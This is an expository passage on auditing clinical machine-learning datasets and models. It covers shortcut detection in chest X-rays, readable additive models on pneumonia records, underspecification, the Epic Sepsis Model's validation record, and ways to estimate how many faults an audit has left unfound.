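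To test this, the researchers trained a model to detect fluid around the lung on 10,000 chest X-rays. All but 25 of the patients with fluid were women, and all but 25 of those without it were men. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. It fell to around zero as they added more men with fluid and women without it.

The patients' sex was about as easy to recover from the internal values of the faulty model as from those of the balanced one, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91 for one type of network. This simpler check would therefore have missed the difference that OSCAR detected.

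This approach requires the auditor to name the attribute, have it on record, and have enough patients in each group to train a balanced model. An auditor who has all this can more easily check the model's accuracy in each group. On balanced test data, one of the faulty models was right for only about 26% of patients in its worst group, which reveals the fault without a heat map.

OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut lies, but in chest X-rays the shortcut was spread widely. Reducing the influence of the regions OSCAR identified raised accuracy in the worst group from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% for another. On photographs of faces, where the signs of sex are in predictable places, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%.

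In 2026, Achara and colleagues extended the method to cases where a shortcut appears in different places in different images. They sorted the individual maps into groups with similar patterns instead of averaging them over the dataset. They tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and slides of lymph nodes, after strongly linking one attribute to the label in each. The groups helped to find mistakes in new images. When the researchers ranked these images by the error rates of the groups the images resembled, the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors in most tests.

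The maps were also used to correct a model while it was running, by weakening the features in suspicious regions and strengthening those in regions that matter for the diagnosis. In one chest X-ray model, five rounds of correction reduced the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of patients from 37 percentage points to 17, with almost no change in overall accuracy. But training on balanced data left a gap of only 10 points, and the correction requires a model trained on balanced data anyway.

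This method also starts from a known, recorded attribute and examines one attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues propose using slice discovery first to suggest which attributes to examine. That order is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step, choosing the attributes, to methods that often fail to find the weak group or leave it unexplained.

### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Image generators offer another way to change an input and see how the output changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short written description, such as "right upper lobe mass". The user must name the finding, but no dataset needs a column for it.

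Two radiologists, one still in training, each judged 400 edited images. They found 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the tool had added what the researchers asked for in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers dropped the other two findings, emphysema and lung nodules, from the rest of the study. They had not mixed in any real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high.

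Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no recorded abnormality, added one finding at a time, and tested four existing models that each detect many diseases. In all four, adding one finding changed the estimates for the others. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for every other finding by between 20 and 58 percentile points. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the models treat any visible illness as a sign of all the others. The models could easily have learned this shortcut from hospital data, because patients with one serious illness often have several.

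The editing tool may itself explain part of the effect. It often added an unrequested enlarged heart, in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those with other findings. A model that then raised its estimate for an enlarged heart was correct. These enlarged hearts can't easily explain why a model would raise its estimate for a hernia after the tool added fluid to the lungs, but the editing may also leave traces that models can detect but radiologists can't see. An auditor could test for such traces by running images through the tool without requesting a new finding and checking whether the predictions still change.

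Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. In internal tests, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real images. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six findings. The new model largely stopped treating one finding as evidence of another, but it slightly overcorrected. Every edited image had been made by adding a single finding, and the model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

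## Using readable models to inspect the data

Explanations of a trained model work best when someone has already identified the fault. An auditor can instead train a readable model, one whose whole learned function a person can inspect directly, and read it to find patterns in the data. This can be worth doing even if the developers plan to release a different model. Caruana argues that a model is much easier to understand than the data it was trained on, and that the reader doesn't have to know in advance what to look for.

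### An additive model with pairs

Caruana's group uses a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes-or-no label, E[y] is the probability p of a "yes", and g turns it into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Each fᵢ is a curve that gives a score for every value of one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ gives a score for every combination of values of two inputs, and software can draw these scores as a heat map. The model adds all the scores to a baseline, β₀, to get the log-odds. If every curve were a straight line and there were no fᵢⱼ terms, the model would be an ordinary logistic regression.

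Training goes as follows:

1. Start with flat curves. Fit a small decision tree to the model's current errors using only one input, and add a little of the result to that input's curve. Move on to the next input, and cycle through them all many times.
2. Freeze the curves. Rank all pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and fit the best few pairs in the same way.
3. Shift each curve up or down until its average score over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to compensate.
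4. Repeat the process on 10 to 100 random resamples of the patients. Average the curves, and use their spread as error bars.

The pneumonia data have 46 inputs, which form 1,035 possible pairs. The model has one term for each input and one for each of the ten pairs selected by cross-validation. These 56 terms are few enough for a person to look at every one. Free software can now fit such models, which are called explainable boosting machines.

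A clinician reads a curve as points added to or subtracted from a patient's risk. A death rate of 10% corresponds to a baseline of about −2.2. Suppose a patient's age adds 0.35, a very high fever adds 1.0, and the other scores cancel out. The total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk. Without the fever, the risk would be 14%.

### Reading the age curve

Caruana and colleagues examined the curve for age closely. These are some of its values:

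| Age | Score |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.27 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 82 | +0.20 |
| 86 | +0.35 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.62, so the predicted odds of dying are about 1.9 times as high for an 86-year-old as for a 40-year-old whose other inputs are the same. The other inputs must be the same because older patients also tend to have more diseases and more often come from nursing homes, and those inputs have their own curves.

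The overall shape is what a doctor would expect. Risk is flat up to age 50, rises slowly until 66, then climbs quickly until about 90. Oddly, it also jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, and it falls above 100, which makes a patient of 105 look safer than one of 95.

Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, because the error bars are fairly narrow. Many patients would have retired at about 65, which could have changed their insurance or how soon they went to a doctor. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, but the error bars are wider. The fall above 100 is probably overfitting, since very few patients were over 95. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns people to look out for jumps at round numbers, which he says almost always come from human behaviour or policy.

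How the curves are fitted also affects what the reader sees. When the group used smooth curves called splines, much of this detail disappeared and accuracy fell to about that of logistic regression.

### What the 2015 re-analysis found

The re-analysis used the same training and test patients as the 1990s study. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger dataset, predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

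| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model did at least as well as the tree-based methods on pneumonia and matched the best of them on readmission. Its lead on pneumonia is too small to mean much, because the test set contained only about 470 deaths. The comparison also leaves out neural networks, the kind of model the original team had worried about.

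The model associated asthma with lower risk, as the 1990s models had. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana's later talks add heart disease. The group suspects that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but proposed investigating further before editing the curves.

The heart-rate curve exposed a different kind of problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. MediQual had entered normal rates as zero, as it had for other findings, so 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. If a hospital gave this model real heart rates, most of its patients would fall in the range where the model had no training data. A histogram would also have revealed this if someone had looked at it.

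### Editing a curve

An editor can delete a term, such as the one for asthma, or redraw its curve. Because each curve averages zero, deleting one leaves the average predicted risk roughly unchanged.

Software can repair the fall above age 100 by preventing the curve from going down. Wherever a score is lower than the one before it, the software replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of patients. If 90 patients aged 95 to 99 have a score of 0.36 and ten older patients have 0.16, all 100 get 0.34.

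Caruana advises developers to keep every suspicious variable during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and only then edit the model. If they drop a variable before training, part of its effect moves into the curves for related inputs, where it is harder to find. He recommends the same approach for race and sex.

An edit can fail without anyone noticing. Part of the asthma effect may be in an interaction term, such as the one for asthma and age, so the editor also has to check the heat maps for these terms. The editor can't use the held-out score to confirm that an edit is right, and a correct edit may well lower it. Editing the readable model also doesn't repair a neural network trained on the same data. To repair the network, the developers have to change the data, the label or the intended use.

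### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that readable models should be the ones in use. By a black box she means a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. Her argument has five premises:

1. **Black boxes are often no more accurate.** When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, simpler methods usually do about as well. Her example is COMPAS, a secret score used in US courts to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences are about as accurate.
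2. **Explanations are never fully faithful.** An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the black box. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.
3. **Even a correct explanation can say too little.** A heat map shows where a network looks but not what it does with that part of the image. In one example, the maps for "husky" and "flute" were nearly the same.
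4. **People can't easily combine a black box with what else they know.** A judge who doesn't know whether a score already includes the seriousness of the crime can't tell how much to adjust it.
5. **Complicated systems invite mistakes.** If people mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task.

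She also argues that such models are likely to exist because many different models usually fit a finite dataset about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read.

The premises aren't equally strong. The fifth is an objection to having many inputs, and an additive model with 130 inputs would be just as prone to typing errors. The second is true almost by definition, but an imperfect explanation can still be good enough to expose a large fault. The second premise also doesn't apply to the more direct method of changing an input and watching the output. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which experiments can test.

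A readable model used only to inspect data has to be accurate enough to pick up the important patterns, but it doesn't have to be the best available. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team correct problems in the dataset, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms would have.

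### Accuracy in recent comparisons

Recent evidence supports the first premise for tabular data, with some exceptions. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular tree-based black boxes, each had 0.917. But its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that it trailed LightGBM by about 0.001.

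*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that its method beat XGBoost on a collection of datasets with numerical labels, but that the best black-box models still outperformed it.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on 11,749 patients from the International Stroke Trial to predict death, and death or dependency, within six months. On patients who joined the trial later, the explainable boosting machine and logistic regression both had AUCs of 0.794. Boosted trees scored 0.792 and neural networks 0.789 to 0.791, so the black-box models offered no advantage here.

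Accuracy can come at the expense of readability, however. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on 300 datasets. It also lost less accuracy than LightGBM when tested on whole regions of the data left out of training, though they didn't test what happens when a shortcut stops working. But their model includes every pair of inputs, which for the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 heat maps.

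Even a few pairs can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the learned shapes are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. He therefore restricts each pair to a simple bump, which made the model somewhat less accurate than with unrestricted pairs. Large models are also hard to inspect. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,400 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. Showing so few terms can explain a prediction, but it's a poor way to search for faults nobody suspects.

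### Correlated inputs can share an effect

Reading curves one at a time can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose that every patient with asthma wheezes and nobody else does. A model could score asthma at −0.6 and wheezing at 0, both at −0.3, or asthma at −1.0 and wheezing at +0.4. All three versions make the same predictions, but in the last one wheezing appears to raise a patient's risk.

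The pneumonia data have an overlap of this kind, because asthma also counts towards each patient's number of chronic diseases. Suppose the asthma term is −0.30 and going from no diseases to one adds 0.10. The total effect of asthma is then −0.20 for someone with no other disease, so the asthma term alone overstates the effect. If an editor deletes that term, asthma will raise the estimated risk by 0.10 through the disease count, which the editor may not intend.

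Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves for the other inputs. An auditor can test this by retraining without one of two related inputs and checking how the other's curve changes. The error bars can't replace this test because they mainly reflect differences in which patients were in each resample.

### Plausible stories and planted faults

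It's easy to think of a plausible explanation for almost any curve. Retirement could explain the jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues favor overfitting as the explanation for the fall above 100, but they also mention that people who reach that age may be unusually robust. A reader who saw only the second explanation might well accept the curve.

The closest recent test of how often readers catch real faults and reject false ones used a language model as the auditor instead of clinicians. Liu and Yang made 24 copies of their stroke models and planted one fault in each. Some copies underestimated the risk of a group of patients, some reversed an established risk factor, and some had an implausible step, for example at a certain age. They mixed these with the eight original models. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send patient data to each model and see the predictions, but couldn't look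 inside.

The language model found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found all 24 planted faults, though Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which kinds of fault to look for. The language model also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real steps that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the readable model.

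Its discoveries about patients were much less reliable. It listed 601 unexpected relationships from the eight original models, but only 11% of them held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships. Some real but weak relationships probably failed because Liu and Yang required statistical significance. Still, a surprising pattern in a model is weak evidence of a fact about patients until someone tests it on other data. Caruana likewise advises comparing the curves with those from other years or datasets.

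The planted faults were large, and Liu and Yang added them to the models' output, not to the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many faults in a dataset an auditor would find, and clinicians might do better or worse than the language model that served as auditor. The result is still a reason not to rely on readable models alone, because the language model found nearly all the faults without seeing inside any of the models it audited, partly by building its own additive approximation of each model, typically with 128 terms.

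### A different model may learn something else

If developers inspect an additive model but release a neural network, the two may have learned different things. Caruana and colleagues say only that they assume other accurate models contain the same jumps in risk with age. Rudin's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because if many different models fit the data equally well, the readable one and the released one can disagree about particular patients.

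The readable model can also miss patterns that involve three or more inputs. In an extreme case, the label is "yes" only when an odd number of three yes-or-no inputs are "yes". If the inputs are independent and evenly split, no single input or pair of inputs helps predict the label, so every curve and heat map would be flat, even though a neural network could learn the rule perfectly.

Comparing the two models' accuracy gives a partial check. If the neural network scores clearly higher, the data contain something that the curves don't show, and the auditor should identify it before release. Equal scores are less informative, because models can reach the same score in different ways. The curves do show that the data contain a misleading pattern that another model could learn. The auditor can test the released model directly, for example by changing "asthma" from no to yes, along with the disease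 count, in a few hundred records.

### Images, text and the gait study

Additive models need inputs that a person can interpret, which single pixels are not. Caruana says these models don't replace neural networks for images or speech. An auditor can still use one to predict the label from an image collection's metadata and see which attributes matter for the prediction.

Rudin points to partly readable networks, such as prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. These comparisons both produce the prediction and explain it. Early versions, which she illustrates with bird photographs, were about as accurate as ordinary networks. If a prototype were the corner of an X-ray with a stamped mark, a radiologist would notice. Reversed colours would be harder to spot, as they are with heat maps.

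*A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis* (Sadeghsalehi, 2025) describes a borderline case of a readable model. The data came from people who walked with motion sensors on the head, the lower back and each foot. A separate network processed each sensor's signal, and the model then gave each sensor an attention weight, so that the four weights added up to 100%. People can read those weights, but not the networks that feed them.

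| Task | Right foot | Left foot | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip arthritis or healthy | 71.0% | 0.1% | 0.990 |
| Stroke or healthy | 77.4% | 0.0% | 0.950 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 52.5% | 11.2% | 0.821 |
| Parkinson's or stroke | 1.5% | 46.8% | 0.657 |

Ignoring one foot makes little sense for conditions that can affect either side. Sadeghsalehi checked the dataset's documentation and found that all 15 patients listed with arthritis in one hip had it on the right. A model trained on them could miss arthritis in the left hip, and the held-out score would not reveal it.

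The arthritis imbalance is a useful find, but the evidence that attention weights reliably detect such problems is weak. The test sets contained only two patients with arthritis and eight with stroke. For the side affected by stroke, Sadeghsalehi cites counts of 47 right, 2 left and 0 ambidextrous, but the word "ambidextrous" suggests that these are counts of handedness. They also add up to 49, although the study lists 47 stroke patients.

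The last row of the table is also hard to explain. If nearly all the stroke patients had a weak right side, the right foot should have helped distinguish them from people with Parkinson's, yet the model gave it almost no weight. Sadeghsalehi suggests that the model had identified the right foot as a confounder, but nothing in its training would teach it to do that. A simpler possibility is that both feet carry much of the same information and each training run happened to rely on one of them, as with correlated inputs in an additive model. Retraining each model several times from different random starts would test this. If someone had thought to count the affected side for each diagnosis, the arthritis imbalance would have been visible without a model.

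## Can every failure be anticipated?

Caruana asks what other bad patterns would have remained in the Pittsburgh researchers' neural network even if they had removed the asthma effect. The later re-analysis found several in the same records, and nobody knows whether it found them all. Caruana thinks most data contain "unexpected landmines" and are much too difficult to understand fully.

His worry can be turned into an argument with four premises:

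1. Data alone can't show whether a signal comes from the illness or from something that happened to accompany it.
2. Auditors find only the problems that they think of or that the dataset has a column for.
3. Models with equal test scores can behave differently in use.
4. Patients, measurements and medical practice differ between hospitals and change over time.

If these are true, no audit before release is guaranteed to find every way a model trained on the data will fail.

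### One table, two causal diagrams

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients will become severely ill. Its records include a blood marker but not the drugs that patients received.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Marker high | 80 | 20 |
| Marker normal | 20 | 80 |

At least two causal diagrams fit this table. An arrow means "causes".

- Diagram A: severe pneumonia → high marker
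- Diagram B: severe pneumonia → drug → high marker

In diagram A, the illness itself raises the marker in 80% of severe cases, and 20% of mild cases have a high marker for unrelated reasons. In diagram B, the illness has no direct effect on the marker, but doctors give 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases a drug that always raises it. Either way, a model that ranks patients by the marker has an AUC of 0.80, including on held-out patients.

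A second hospital gives the drug to half of its patients, regardless of how ill they are. If diagram A is right, the model's AUC there is still 0.80. If diagram B is right, half the severe cases and half the mild ones have a high marker, and the AUC is 0.50.

An auditor who has only the first hospital's table must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so will be wrong in one of them. Data from a million more patients at that hospital would not help, because both diagrams predict the same percentages.

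However, auditors rarely have only one table. Records from the second hospital would show which diagram is correct, since the link between marker and severity would persist under diagram A and vanish under diagram B. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point to a family of methods that similarly use data from several environments to look for relationships that hold in all of them. Medical knowledge can also help. A pharmacist who knew that the drug raises the marker would ask for the prescribing records and look only at patients who never received it. Among those patients, diagram A predicts a link and diagram B predicts none.

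Both remedies depend on variation that the data may not have. Extra hospitals help only if they differ in the relevant practice, and the 78 hospitals in the pneumonia data may not have differed in how they treated asthmatics. The pharmacist's comparison requires severely ill patients who didn't get the drug, and there are none if doctors gave it to every severe case. A link that changes between hospitals is also ambiguous, because differences in laboratories or in the mix of patients could also cause the change.

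The first premise is therefore true as stated, but weaker than it sounds. Researchers can often use data, combined with variation and medical knowledge, to decide between two diagrams, but only if someone has drawn the second one.

### Problems that nobody thought to look for

Drawing the second diagram is the hard part. Even ten yes-or-no attributes produce too many combinations to test with 10,000 patients. G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes. People who saw explanations of faulty dog-breed models mostly didn't reject the models unless someone had warned them.

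However, real failures tend to repeat. Treatment hides a risk, the diagnosis can be predicted from which scanner was used, or the label records what the staff did rather than what the patient had. For example, finding the patterns that the original team missed in the pneumonia data required no new ideas. A checklist of past failures, followed by some open-ended searching, could plausibly have caught them all in the 1990s.

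It is much less clear how many faults such a search catches in general. The available figures come from planted faults and vary widely. Liu and Yang's language-model auditor found nearly every planted fault, while the slice discovery method Domino found only about a third of its planted weak groups. The tasks were too different to compare fairly, but the results suggest that the share of faults found depends heavily on their size and kind. Nobody has a real clinical dataset whose faults are all known, so this share cannot be measured for real faults.

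Past failures are also a biased guide, since people can list only the failures someone noticed. Faults that are hard to notice will be missing from most checklists even if they are common.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of one language model that differed only in their random starting values. They then gave each version stress tests for particular weaknesses, such as confusion over misspelt words. A version's result on one test was a poor guide to its results on most of the others. If clinical models behave the same way, passing ten checks is weak evidence that a model will pass an eleventh. But it is far from certain that they do, because the experiment tested versions of only one model, on language tasks.

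### Equal scores, different behaviour

Some failures depend on training choices that an audit of the data cannot reveal. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, determine which of those models the developers get.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts reveal only that difference. Two invented settings show how much this leaves open:

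| β | D | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 per day | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 per day | 4.5% |

Both settings fit the counts from the first weeks equally well, so a program that adjusts β and D to match those counts may return either one, depending on its starting values.

To look for the same thing in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail. They confirmed that the versions scored nearly the same on held-out data, then tested them under conditions the ordinary test didn't cover. If every version fails in the same way, the data are the likely cause. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model trained to get the best score on those images would use the ink. If the versions fail to different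 degrees, the data didn't determine which behavior the model would learn.

They ran four medical experiments, and the evidence from them is uneven.

Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small (287 against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that size alone didn't explain the difference. The match between estimated risks and actual rates of disease was nearly identical for two of the versions on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly between them on the new one.

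Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Chance could explain this for three of the four skin types tested, and the evidence for the fourth was modest (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

The experiment most relevant to hospital records tested fifteen versions of a model that predicted sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The versions covered three kinds of network, with five random starts each, and scored similarly on held-out data. When the researchers shifted the time of day of every entry and removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing the injury, scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random start each changed many of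 their decisions, mostly at different times or for different patients. In a preliminary test, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out data, so the others hadn't needed to rely on them.

Even very simple models can be underspecified. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. In a large research database, all 1,000 models did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on the other participants varied widely. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so picking the best model on the British data would have been little better than picking at random.

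An auditor can learn from the data that the timing of blood tests predicts kidney injury, but not how heavily the next model will rely on that timing. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat its stress tests, even if the earlier version passed them.

This is arguably a fault in training, not in the dataset, and developers might address it by training several versions and releasing the one that behaves best. D'Amour and colleagues partly agree, since the versions tie on the ordinary test and choosing among them on other grounds need not reduce accuracy. But developers need a test for the condition that will matter, and they may not have images from a camera that their customers will buy in three years. The experiments also show only that the versions differed, not that any of the differences would have harmed a patient.

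### Hospitals differ, and they change

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a good result from external validation shows only how a model performed in one place at one time.

Because patients vary, a model's performance can change from one group to another. When researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, its average AUC was 0.77, but the AUC expected in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. A lower AUC isn't always due to a flaw in the model. Across 104 models of heart disease risk, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk.

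Measurements also vary between clinicians. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20%, depending on which clinician had examined them. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked about it more thoroughly than others. More careful measurement at a new hospital can make a model perform worse if it was trained on careless measurements.

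And both change over time. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland by a growing margin:

| | Average estimated risk | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of study (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of study (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Its AUC showed no steady decline over those years. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

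### The Epic Sepsis Model

One well-known model that fell short of its users' expectations predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

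In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more cases and the AUC would stay the same.

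Much of the gap seems to come from how Epic built the model rather than from its move to a new hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when staff acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the model's inputs. A model built this way can score well by detecting that doctors have already started treatment. Becker's Hospital Review reports that when a later study counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, performance dropped from 62% to 53%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote that study, suspected that the inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

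These faults are in the labels and the timing of inputs, and a dataset audit is meant to find them. The case that critics most often cite against trusting a developer's test score therefore also supports auditing.

Differences between hospitals also mattered. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model and got an average AUC of 0.65. One of the three covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A single team made all nine measurements, so different definitions of sepsis are unlikely to explain the spread. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*,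 perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that addressed the earlier criticisms, used a more flexible kind of model, and let each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. This time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Because several things changed at once, the study can't show how much of the gain came from repairing the labels and inputs, but finding those faults seems to have been useful.

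To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system still had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria before then, and the study had to exclude them. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

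Even at one hospital, a model's measured performance can depend on how it is evaluated. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at three hospitals without showing its output to staff. When they used each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method makes the model look better because, for patients who developed sepsis, it counts only the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a single model's performance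 also varied substantially between three common definitions of sepsis.

Some of this was foreseeable. Someone who knew both hospitals could have predicted that a cancer centre would be harder for the model than a community hospital, or that slow blood counts would leave a gap. Developers with data from several hospitals can also hold out each one in turn for testing, to get an idea of how much results vary. But Van Calster and colleagues point out that even good results at dozens of hospitals don't guarantee good results at the next one, and nobody has data on future patients.

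### How strong the argument is

The argument refutes any claim that an audit is complete. The two-diagram example is enough to show this, because the same records are compatible with both a sound model and a useless one. Models can also fail because of arbitrary differences in training or later changes in clinical practice, and these causes may not be in the dataset.

Audits can be worthwhile even though no search is certain to find every problem. That uncertainty alone doesn't establish how many problems remain or how much harm they would do. Proofreading and medical examinations can also miss things, and people have good reason to do both. In the invented asthma example, finding one pattern prevents 150 deaths among the next 1,000 asthmatics, whether or not other patterns stay hidden. Ordinary questions about treatment and the origin of the labels would have raised both the asthma effect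 and the issue with the sepsis labels.

The argument does limit what an auditor can honestly say afterwards. The auditor can report which problems they looked for, how they looked and what they found, but cannot claim that the dataset has no hidden problems.

### Estimating how many problems are left

An auditor would still like to know how many problems remain. To get a rough estimate, two people can audit the same dataset separately and compare their lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

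Suppose the first auditor finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second auditor found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that is also the share of all problems that the second auditor found, then 10 is half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, which leaves about 4.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 4 would have given a total of 30, with 12 still unfound, while an overlap of 8 would have given a total of 15, with 1 unfound.

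The method also relies on several assumptions:

- The auditors work independently. If they share a checklist or talk to each other, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.
- Every problem is about equally easy to find. This is the assumption most likely to fail.
- Every item is a real problem, and the auditors can tell when they have found the same one. False alarms rarely match, so they inflate the estimate, and somebody has to confirm the finds before counting them.
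- The dataset and its intended use stay the same. A new use can turn a harmless pattern into a problem.

Suppose a dataset has 10 obvious problems and 40 that nobody could find without a column the hospital never recorded. Two auditors each find 9 of the obvious ones, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 10, although there are 50. It estimates how many problems people like these two auditors could find, so the result is better read as a minimum.

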